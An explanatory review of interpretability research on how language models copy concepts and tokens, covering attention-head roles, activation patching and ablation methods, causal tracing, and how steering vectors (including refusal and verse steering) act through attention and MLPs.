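Removing token-copying heads can make a model paraphrase text it is asked to copy, as expected if only the meaning still reaches the output. With 32 token-copying heads removed, out of 1,024 heads in total, Llama-2-7b changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times" when repeating a sentence by Nabokov, and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension. These are single examples,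 and the other three models' versions of the loop were not equivalent to the original.

The split is less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept-copying heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token-copying heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Even in Llama-2-7b, removing concept-copying heads did less damage to translation when every word was a single token. The distinction between a word and its tokens matters less in that case, so token-copying heads may be able to help.

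Concept-copying heads also carry meaning between languages. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then output the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they used the top 80 heads, about 8% of the total.

Function-vector heads, whose outputs specify which task the model should do, had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues moved these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the same word, but into English instead of Russian. But moving the outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not produce Italian.

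### The concept lens and the token lens

If certain heads read meaning, their weights should indicate where in a vector the meaning is. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this on Llama-2-7b, the only model in the study. They took the set $C_{80}$ of the top 80 concept-copying heads and added up their OV matrices:

$$L = \sum_{(\ell,k)\, \in\, C_{80}} W_O^{\ell,k}\, W_V^{\ell,k}.$$

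Multiplying a vector $h$ by this matrix, the concept lens, gives the sum of what all 80 heads would write if each attended only to $h$. The token lens is the same sum over the top 80 token-copying heads. Because the heads come from different layers and $h$ comes from only one, the lens applies many of them to vectors they would never receive in a normal run, so it is an approximation, though it works in practice.

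The test is the classic word analogy. To get a vector for Athens, they ran the model on "She travelled to Athens" and saved the vector at the last token of the word, at a chosen layer. They did the same for the other words, and then checked whether

$$L\,h_{\text{Athens}} - L\,h_{\text{Greece}} + L\,h_{\text{China}}$$

was closer to $L\,h_{\text{Beijing}}$ than to the transformed vector of any other word in the task. The concept lens raised accuracy to 80%, from 47% for the raw vectors. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when given five worked examples in its prompt.

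To see why a linear map can help, suppose the vectors have three coordinates: whether the word is a capital, which country it concerns, and something about its spelling.

| Word | Capital | Country | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| China | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Beijing | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Athens − Greece + China comes to (1, 3, 4). The first two coordinates match Beijing's, but the third, which represents spelling, is 6 away from Beijing's, so the nearest word is China, at a distance of 3.2. A lens that drops the spelling coordinate gives (1, 3), which is Beijing. Feucht and colleagues found a similar pattern in real errors on several tasks, where the wrong answer was frequently one of the words in the sum.

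The pattern reverses for changes of spelling, with the token lens doing best on analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses can make nouns plural, which changes the meaning as well as the spelling, but only the token lens can turn "search" into "searches", where the ending mainly marks agreement with the subject. The choice of heads matters, because a third lens that sums the OV matrices of all the heads in the model does worse than the better of the two on every task except those involving adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

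The opposites task cannot work with any lens, because it would require possible − impossible = impossible − possible, which holds only if the two words have the same vector.

Results from the token lens also qualify the finding about erasure. The lens can be used to recover a word's form from the vector at its last token, so that vector must still contain some information about the wording. However, many of the test words are probably single tokens, and erasure occurs in words that span several tokens.

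In Llama-2-7b, one head's OV matrix has rank at most 128, but 80 of them together have full rank, 4,096, so neither lens projects onto a smaller "meaning" or "wording" subspace. To test whether a smaller subspace would be enough, Feucht and colleagues kept only the $r$ largest singular values of each lens and set the rest to zero. Accuracy on the tasks they checked held up down to $r = 256$, a sixteenth of the dimensions, so the information these analogies need fits in a fairly small subspace. The 256 dimensions for meaning could still overlap with the 256 for wording.

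### Concept and language in a vision-language model

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a similar split in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They showed the model a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside one of the shapes, such as the star. To find heads that fetch the answer from the correct panel, they replaced each head's query vector in turn with the one from a run about another panel, and measured how far the answer moved toward that panel's letter. They gave the name gaze heads to the top 32 of the 1,152 heads in the model's language part. Replacing the queries of all 32 together changed the answer to the other panel's letter in 74.0% of cases.

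A letter is the same in every language, so this task can't show whether gaze heads carry a concept or a word. For that, Gandikota and colleagues used coloured shapes and questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. They took the outputs of one set of heads from a run with a different image and a different language, and inserted them into the current run:

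| Heads patched | Shape changes, language stays | Language changes, shape stays |
|---|---|---|
| 32 gaze heads | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 language heads | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| 32 random heads | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A separate search found the language heads, which move the answer toward its equivalent in the other run's language. The two main figures are not perfectly comparable, because that search used the coloured shapes and the search for gaze heads used letters. The 32 best heads from a new search on the coloured shapes changed the shape in every case.

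The gaze heads' combined output favors English even when the question is in German or French. Decoded with the logit lens, it gave the English name of the shape for every image when the question was in German, and for 84% of images when it was in French. For the remaining images it gave the Chinese name, and never the German or French one. The language heads supply the language, and the late MLPs combine it with the concept to produce a word. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the language heads but held the last three MLPs at their original outputs, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases.

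### Whether a head has only one role

Copying scores suggest that most heads specialise in either concepts or tokens. In the four models of the dual-route study, concept-copying and token-copying scores are either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. But a few heads in each model score near the top on both, and some concept-copying heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The top concept-copying head in both Llama models is also the top function-vector head by a wide margin, even though concept-copying heads and function-vector heads, as groups, have opposite effects on translation.

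Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, measured the overlap for the translation of whole sentences. They gave models corrupted example translations, which were either correct but in a mixture of wrong languages, or in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences. They then patched single heads to find which ones restored the target language and which restored the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all the heads in either set) of 0.13. Lasnier and colleagues fairly describe the sets as mostly disjoint, but for two sets of equal size, an index of 0.13 means that 23% of each set is also in the other, compared with about 5% for two random sets. Heads that matter for one part of translation are therefore more likely than average to matter for the other.

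In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), only nine of the "repetition heads" were among the 150 heads with the highest concept scores. Removing the repetition heads made the model less accurate but did not degrade the concept representation in later heads, whereas removing random heads did degrade it. Evidently, a head can improve a model's accuracy on a task without helping to build the concept the task is about.

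### How roles depend on the task

When Gandikota and colleagues patched the same 32 gaze heads in a task with small drawings of objects, the model named the other run's object in only 9.8% of cases, whereas patching them had changed the shape in 82.0% of cases. A new search on the drawings found 32 heads that switched the object in 86.1% of cases, and 14 of these were among the original gaze heads. The original 16 language heads carried over better, changing the language in 87.6% of cases, and a new search found 10 of them again. Any head that carries "the concept" may therefore carry only certain concepts, such as letters and simple shapes.

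Testing a head on a narrow task can also make it look more specialised than it is. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, searched four vision-language models for heads that read printed words in images. Removing the top 10% of heads destroyed this ability. But when they forced the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". A lens built from these heads' OV matrices, in the same way as the concept lens, also gave sensible words for parts of images without any text. Tests on printed words alone would have led to the conclusion that these heads read spelling.

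A head that matters in one study may not matter in another. Lasnier and colleagues compared their heads with those from an earlier study of single-word translation in Llama-2-7B. Four of that study's top five were language heads, but the most important one had almost no effect on whole sentences. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) ran a new search for concept-copying heads, using its own data on which pronoun belongs to which person. Removing the heads it found greatly reduced accuracy. This supports the idea that models copy concepts in other tasks too, but it doesn't show that the same heads always do it.

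Which heads appear more important can depend on the measure as much as on the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in three models. Removing function-vector heads harmed accuracy more on tasks taught by a few examples, while removing induction heads did more harm to a score based on the difference in prediction loss between tokens.

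Most of these searches also rank heads one at a time, which can miss heads that substitute for each other. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five induction heads identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of the model's gain from copying. Removing the larger group they belonged to eliminated nearly all of that gain, even though the group's other heads had almost no effect individually.

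When researchers remove heads, backups can also hide the role those heads play. Gandikota and colleagues set the outputs of the 16 language heads to zero, and the model then answered 99.6% of the German questions and 88.4% of the French ones in English, but none of the Chinese ones. The 16 heads can still affect Chinese, because setting them to their average outputs for English questions turned every Chinese answer into English. The model apparently has a second source for Chinese, since removing 64 further heads along with the 16 turned 90% of the Chinese answers into English, while removing those 64 alone turned none.

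## Patching and ablation tests of which components a concept passes through

Activation patching, which the searches for concept-copying heads and gaze heads both used, tests which components affect a model's answer.

### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations. The answer is "Rome".
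2. Run it on a contrasting prompt, "The Louvre is in". The answer is "Paris".
3. Run the contrasting prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run. Every later component then recomputes its output.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", and repeat for the other components.

If $m$ is a score that is high for the clean answer and low for the contrasting one, the recovered effect is

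$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{contrast}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{contrast}}}.$$

It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean score. The metric $m$ is usually the logit difference, which is the model's pre-softmax score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris".

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the contrasting run. Patching head A raises it from −4 to −2, so $R$ = 2/8 = 0.25. Patching heads A and B together raises it to 0, so $R$ = 0.5 and each head contributes 0.25. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Rome" is 98.2% in the clean run, 1.8% in the contrasting run, 11.9% with A patched and 50% with both patched. Calculated from these probabilities, $R$ is 0.10 for A and 0.50 for the pair, so B seems to matter about four times as much as A only because it was added second.

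Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason, but warn that this metric can produce false positives. The contrasting run strongly favours "Paris", so a patch that only damages the model will lower the score for "Paris" and look like a partial recovery of "Rome".

A patch with no effect is also hard to interpret. It does not show that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, interprets it that way. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron that responds only when both words are present there. The head is essential, but restoring its clean output in a contrasting prompt of random words has no effect because "Peace" is still missing.

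Patching in the opposite direction would find the head, because inserting its output from the random prompt into the clean run stops the model from predicting "Prize". Copying clean activations into a contrasting run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying contrasting activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising only one changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer.

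In denoising, a late component's clean activation already reflects the clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it can restore the answer even if the important computation happened much earlier. A large recovered effect at layer 20 therefore does not show that the concept first appears there.

The components that patching can find also depend on how the two prompts differ. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre traces the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of the same sentence traces the language. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but it misses any component that makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

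### Ablation, path patching and gradient approximations

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model does. It needs no contrasting prompt, but it estimates the effect of losing everything the component wrote, including information unrelated to the concept. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, since an activation of zero has no special meaning, but they recommend patching with a contrasting prompt in most cases.

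Patching or ablating a head changes the input to every later component that reads from it, whereas path patching changes the input to only one of them. If head A affects the answer, it may do so only through head B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads A's contribution and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes the output only if A writes to it directly.

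These methods are slow, because each component needs its own run. For Llama-3-8B, patching every head separately takes 1,024 runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of $m$:

$$\Delta m \approx \nabla_z m \cdot (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{contrast}}),$$

where $z$ is the component's activation and the gradient comes from the contrasting run. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

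Attribution patching gives a good estimate only if the output responds roughly linearly to the patch. If $m = z^2$ and the patch moves $z$ from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so attribution patching would estimate no effect and miss the component. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. In this example, averaging at the midpoints of ten equal steps gives exactly 1.

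### Causal tracing and the location of facts

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to look for facts in GPT models. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of writing a contrasting prompt, then restored clean activations at one token over several neighbouring layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. A patch that raised it to 0.5 would have a recovered effect of 0.499/0.922, or 0.54.

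Causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token, and to attention in later layers at the prompt's final token. Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) also found that later attention layers bring the answer to the final token. On this account, the MLPs add facts about the Space Needle to the last token of "Needle", and attention later copies the relevant fact to the prompt's final token, where the model must answer. Meng and colleagues used the traces to design ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one MLP's weights. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, where restoring activations had a large effect on average.

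Tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the strength of a fact's trace at a layer and the success of editing the fact there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

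ROME's high success rate makes the test less decisive, because it left little variation for tracing to explain. Average edit success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing effects were only weakly related to edit success even for the goal designed to resemble causal tracing most closely, which was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

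Causal tracing measures where a run carries information about a fact, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that information, which may be possible at many layers. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong, and it seems to have been useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens. Still, their result undermines the common practice of treating a successful edit as confirmation of a location, because the edit might have worked just as well somewhere else.

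### Generative Causal Mediation

Hase and colleagues changed weights to replace facts. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether patching can identify good attention heads for adding a steering vector. Most patching experiments score a single output token, but a concept such as verse affects a whole answer, so their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), scores complete answers.

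It starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as the same question with the instruction "Respond in prose" or "Respond in verse". The model answers both, which gives an original answer $r_o$ and a contrasting answer $r_c$, each about 128 tokens long. The next step is to run the original prompt $p_o$ with one head's output $z$ taken from the contrasting prompt, and compute

$$\log P(r_c \mid p_o, z \leftarrow z_c) - \log P(r_o \mid p_o, z \leftarrow z_c).$$

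At this stage the model only assigns probabilities to two fixed answers, so nobody has to judge generated text. The formula does not subtract the unpatched value, which is the same for every head and so does not affect the ranking. The heads with the highest average scores over 50 pairs are chosen for steering.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered selected attention heads in Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B to make the models do three things: refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku that the user says they love, and write verse instead of prose. They compared five ways to rank heads: activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts (setting a head's output to zero), the accuracy of linear probes, and random choice. They steered the chosen heads by adding a mean-difference vector, by overwriting the output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts, or with ReFT,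 a trained edit. For each combination of model, task, ranking method and steering method, they tried 12 percentages of heads, from 1% to 100%, and 10 steering coefficients, for a total of 16,200 settings.

An answer counted as a success only if Llama-3.1-70B gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The table lists success rates for SOLAR with mean-difference vectors, averaged over the 120 combinations of coefficient and share of heads. It also lists the average over all models, tasks and steering methods.

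| Task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Verse | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All models, tasks and methods | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

These averages are low partly because they include coefficients that are too weak or too strong. For every model and task except refusal in SOLAR, at least one setting succeeded at least 80% of the time while steering no more than 5% of the heads. Attribution patching did as well as full patching with much less computation, although it is known to be less accurate in the first and last layers.

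Probes sometimes choose better heads than patching does. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues overwrote the heads' outputs in SOLAR, the heads chosen by probes scored 0.61 on sycophancy and 0.33 on verse, compared with 0.46 and 0.13 for those chosen by patching. With mean-difference vectors, at least one GCM variant beat the baseline in 94% of comparisons, but with ReFT this fell to 44%, apparently because training can make up for a poor choice of heads.

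The probes also read each head only at the final token of the prompt and answer, while patching scores the effect on every token of the answer. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from reading one token instead of many, and not from the difference between correlation and causation. Knockouts may have failed because they remove heads while the model processes the original prompt, which lacks the concept. A head that would otherwise carry "verse" does not carry it in that run, so removing the head may do little.

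Sycophancy was an easy test, since on the original prompts even a random 3% of the heads could give a 100% success rate. The contrasting prompts also don't fully establish which concept the heads carry. The refusal pairs differ in harmfulness ("plant a bomb" against "plant a flower"), and models can encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. The haiku pairs differ in the user's opinion, so their top heads may mainly carry that opinion.

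Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same 50 pairs to choose heads, compute vectors and measure success. On new datasets, the best configurations succeeded in 10–30% of cases for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model. Steering every head with an unscaled vector worked about as well for some models and tasks, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. On the original prompts, it did little harm to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Those scores fell most when GCM steered small sets of heads. The results partly support Hase and colleagues, because steering every head sometimes works too, although the choice of heads matters a great deal when steering only a few.

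### How a refusal vector acts on attention

GCM patches the unsteered model to decide where to steer. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) instead patched steered versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to trace how a refusal vector added at one layer reaches the output. The basic vector is the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two vectors at the same layer, one to make responses with the desired behaviour more likely and one to make the model prefer those responses to ones without it.

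Cheng and colleagues fed the same complete response, token by token, to two runs that differed only in whether the steering vector was present. Wherever the runs predicted different next tokens, the score was the logit difference between those two tokens. The researchers estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to this score using integrated gradients, which here average the gradient over ten increasing steering coefficients. They then averaged these estimates over all positions where the predictions differed.

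The strongest connections form a circuit. Cheng and colleagues tested it by steering the model while holding all other connections at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections in Gemma (900 of 8,790), 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logit difference, and the remaining connections recovered almost none. They found and tested the circuits on the same two sets of prompts, so the circuits might fit new prompts somewhat less well.

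The three vectors point in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but roughly 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit also appear in a larger one. This measure of overlap is generous because it ignores connections found only in the larger circuit. Cheng and colleagues found better evidence that the circuits are similar when they steered with one vector but let it act only through another vector's circuit. Most of the effect remained, whereas a random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10% of it.

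To see what the vector does to attention, recall that a head adds $a_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V h_j$ at position $i$. If steering adds $\alpha s$ to every $h_j$, then, leaving out normalisation, the head adds

$$a_i' = W_O \sum_j A'_{ij} W_V h_j + \alpha W_O W_V s.$$

The last term simplifies because the attention weights sum to 1. Cheng and colleagues call the vector $W_O W_V s$ the head's steering value vector. Normalisation rescales the coordinates of $s$ by fixed weights and makes the term's size depend on the text, but the term's direction stays the same for every prompt. Steering can therefore affect a head by changing its attention weights from $A$ to $A'$ (the QK part) or by changing what it copies (the OV part). The steering value vector is the direct contribution to the OV part. The vectors $h_j$ also change in later layers, as the effects of earlier heads and MLPs accumulate.

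Cheng and colleagues removed these effects one at a time. The table shows how often models still answered harmless requests when the vector was supposed to make them refuse, so a lower number means steering worked better.

| Effect of steering removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| On attention weights | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| On everything heads copy | 57% | 99% | 49% |
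| Steering value vectors only | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Averaged over tests that induced refusal and tests that suppressed it, fixing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by 9%, and fixing what heads copy reduced it by 64%. Attention weights may have played a small role partly because Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every token, so a head received the same extra content wherever it attended. The effect of a vector added at only a few tokens could depend much more on whether heads attend to those tokens.

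The circuits broadly agree with these results. For the mean-difference vector in Gemma, none of the 100 strongest connections lead to queries or keys, while 16 lead to values and 50 to MLPs. In Llama's full circuit, however, 44% of the connections lead to queries or keys, though most of these are weak. Cheng and colleagues did not study in detail what the MLPs do.

When decoded with the logit lens, the steering value vectors from head 1 of layer 16 in Gemma give words like "forbidding" for all three steering methods. Head 6 of layer 25 gives harm-related words for the mean-difference and preference-trained vectors, but none appear among the top 100 tokens for the vector trained on single responses. That vector decodes to unrelated tokens by itself, yet several heads turn it into words such as "never" and "prohibition". The contribution of head 6 of layer 17 opposes the others, giving harm-related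 words only after its sign is reversed. Cheng and colleagues picked the displayed words by hand from the top 20, so these readings are suggestive at best.

These circuits show how an added vector produces refusal, but a model may refuse through other circuits when it is not steered. The study covers one concept and one steering layer per model.

### Backup heads, interactions and unusual states

Backups like the one for Chinese answers in Qwen3-VL-8B also exist in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers ablate a name mover, a backup head starts to do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would make it appear to add only 0.3.

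The effect of patching two heads together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose heads A and B do not read from each other, and let $a$ and $b$ be 0 when the corresponding head is unpatched and 1 when it is patched. Patching either head alone adds 1 whether the output is $a + b$ or $a + b + ab$, but patching both adds 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single patches leave more undetermined as the number of heads grows. If the output is a cubic function of the heads' outputs and the heads affect one another linearly, single patches leave 3 of 10 degrees of freedom undetermined with two heads, and 40 of 56 with five.

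Their remedy is to run the missing combinations and compute

$$T = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0),$$

where $Y$ is the output for each combination. $T$ is 0 for the first toy model and 1 for the second. In GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues applied this test to name movers and the earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. In a typical run, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size, though the largest change in such a run was 17%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. So the effects of these heads nearly add up, but the test leaves out the main link between them. Kadu and colleagues set the name mover's output themselves, which prevents the earlier head from changing where the name mover attends and what it writes.

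Patching also creates combinations of activations that no text would produce. For example, patching a vector from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run places it among vectors about a different landmark. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push representations outside the model's natural distribution. A large patching effect could therefore come from a mechanism that the model never uses on real text.

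*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, is designed to detect such cases. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's activations in normal runs and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which is scaled by the usual spread, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and potentially misleading otherwise. The threshold of 2 seems far too low for long vectors. In a Gaussian with 128 coordinates, an ordinary sample is about 11 away from the mean by this measure, so the library would flag almost everything unless it rescales the distance. The rule also treats every large effect from an unusual activation as suspect, although some will be genuine. Unusual activations are acceptable for steering a model if the output is good, but they weaken any claim about which components the model uses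 by itself.

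## Steering vectors taken from different tokens

To compute a steering vector, a researcher has to choose a source token, whose representation goes into the calculation. Many studies use the last or second-to-last token of the prompt for every layer and concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by changing the source token while keeping the prompts, extraction method and injection site the same.

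### Four source tokens and 512 concepts

The 512 concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, experts (such as a number theorist), personas (such as Aristotle) and topophiles (people who love a particular place). Each concept has 400 prompts, half with a concept prefix. Every prompt ends with the four template tokens that open Llama-3.1-8B's turn: a marker that starts a header, the word "assistant", a marker that ends the header, and a newline.

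A method called the recursive feature machine (RFM) turned the representations of the chosen token into a concept vector, separately at each layer. RFM first fits a function $f$ that predicts from a representation $x$ whether the prompt had the prefix. It then takes the gradient $g(x)$ of $f$ at each representation and computes the average over all the prompts,

$$M = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x)\,g(x)^{\top}\big],$$

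which is largest in the directions along which the prediction changes fastest, and fits $f$ again with a measure of distance that gives those directions more weight. After several rounds, the top eigenvector of $M$ becomes the concept vector. To steer, the researchers added each layer's vector at every token position in layers 2 to 32, whichever token the vector came from.

The steered model answered five questions per concept, each in at most 20 words. For fears, one question was "What is the scariest thing in the world?" GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it fitted the concept and 0 if not. The researchers tried six steering coefficients and kept the best score for each question. The table gives the average score for each class. Its last row uses a rule, explained below, that chooses a token for each layer.

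| Source token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header start | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Header end | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

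For fears, steering vectors taken from the start of the header succeed about seven times as often as those taken from the end. For moods, vectors from the end succeed on almost every question, while those from the start fail on more than a quarter.

This reversal also occurs without RFM. With mean-difference vectors, the header start scored 72.5% on fears and the header end scored 5.9%, while on moods the header start scored 53.9% and the header end scored 97.1%. Three other extraction methods gave the same reversal. But the token with the best average depends on the method, as it is the header start for four of the methods and the header end for linear regression.

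The percentages are shares of questions, although the paper describes 78.2% as the share of concepts for which steering worked fully. Keeping the best of six answers raises every figure. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of fitting the concept, 47% of questions would count as successes. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer fits the concept, so a wrong answer that sounds right could pass. When steered towards a theoretical computer scientist, Llama-3.3-70B asked about "the NP-completeness of the halting problem", which is not NP-complete.

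None of this easily explains a 64-point gap between two tokens, because the judge and the coefficients were the same for both. The coefficients came from earlier work that used the header end, so any bias in them should have favoured that token.

In an example from Davarmanesh and colleagues, steering towards a fear of bacteria with the header-end vector produced a frightened answer about an endless nightmare that didn't mention bacteria. In another, a vector for a behavioural economist, taken from the newline, produced a cognitive psychologist. In these cases the vector seems to have captured the general kind of concept but not the specific one. That could explain why moods, which have no object, work so well at the header end. It wouldn't explain why experts, who also need a specific subject, do better with the header end than with the header start.

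### Why token identity does not predict the best source

Suppose that the quality of a source token depended only on its identity, and that some concepts were simply harder to steer than others. The success rate for token $t$ and class $c$ would then be

$$s(t,c) = q(t) + e(c),$$

and the gap between two tokens would be the same for every class. In fact, the header start is 64.2 points ahead of the header end for fears and 26.5 points behind it for moods. A more complicated formula would not help if it still ranked the tokens by a fixed quality, because the order of the two tokens reverses.

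Every prompt ends with the same four tokens in the same order. A token's identity determines only its starting vector, so the difference between fears and moods must come from what the layers added afterwards.

Llama's standard chat format provides an even simpler example. The header-start marker at the end of the prompt gives the best steering vectors for fears, but the same marker also opens the user's turn. That earlier copy comes before the prefix, so the causal mask keeps its vectors identical in prompts with and without the prefix. A mean-difference vector taken from it would therefore be exactly zero at every layer.

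Within this one template, a token's identity is still somewhat useful as a guide, since "assistant" gave the worst results in four of the five classes. But each token also has a fixed position in the template. The header start cannot attend to the other three tokens, while the newline can attend to all of them, so the differences in their results could come from the tokens' order as much as from their identity.

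### Choosing the token by its attention to the prefix

Four tokens and 32 layers allow $4^{32}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can test them all. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose the token at layer $\ell$ with

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{j=1}^{P} A^{\ell}_{t,j}(p).$$

The sum is the total attention from token $t$ to the $P$ prefix tokens in prompt $p$. The inner maximum is the highest value of this total across prompts, and the rule selects the token for which that value is largest. It most often selected the header start for fears and the header end and newline for moods, which is consistent with the results for fixed tokens.

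The rule averages 78.2%, compared with 49.3% for the header end, which earlier work on this benchmark used for every concept. Much of this improvement is possible without the rule. Using the header start for every concept gives 61.3%, and using the best fixed token for each class would give 73.5%. But finding the best tokens would require running the whole evaluation for each candidate token, whereas the rule needs only the attention weights.

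For four of the five classes, the rule was within two points of the best fixed token. On fears it was slightly worse (72.7% against 74.5%), though with mean-difference vectors it was slightly better (75.6% against 72.5%).

Experts were the exception. For them, the rule scored 78.6%, compared with 54.7% for the best fixed token, and it was at least 15 points ahead with all five extraction methods. The best token for experts must therefore vary, either between layers or between individual experts. The class averages don't show which, because the rule selects a token separately for each concept and layer. Its selections do change with depth. For Aristotle in Llama-3.3-70B, it selected the header end at layer 17, the newline at layer 18 and the header end again at layer 36.

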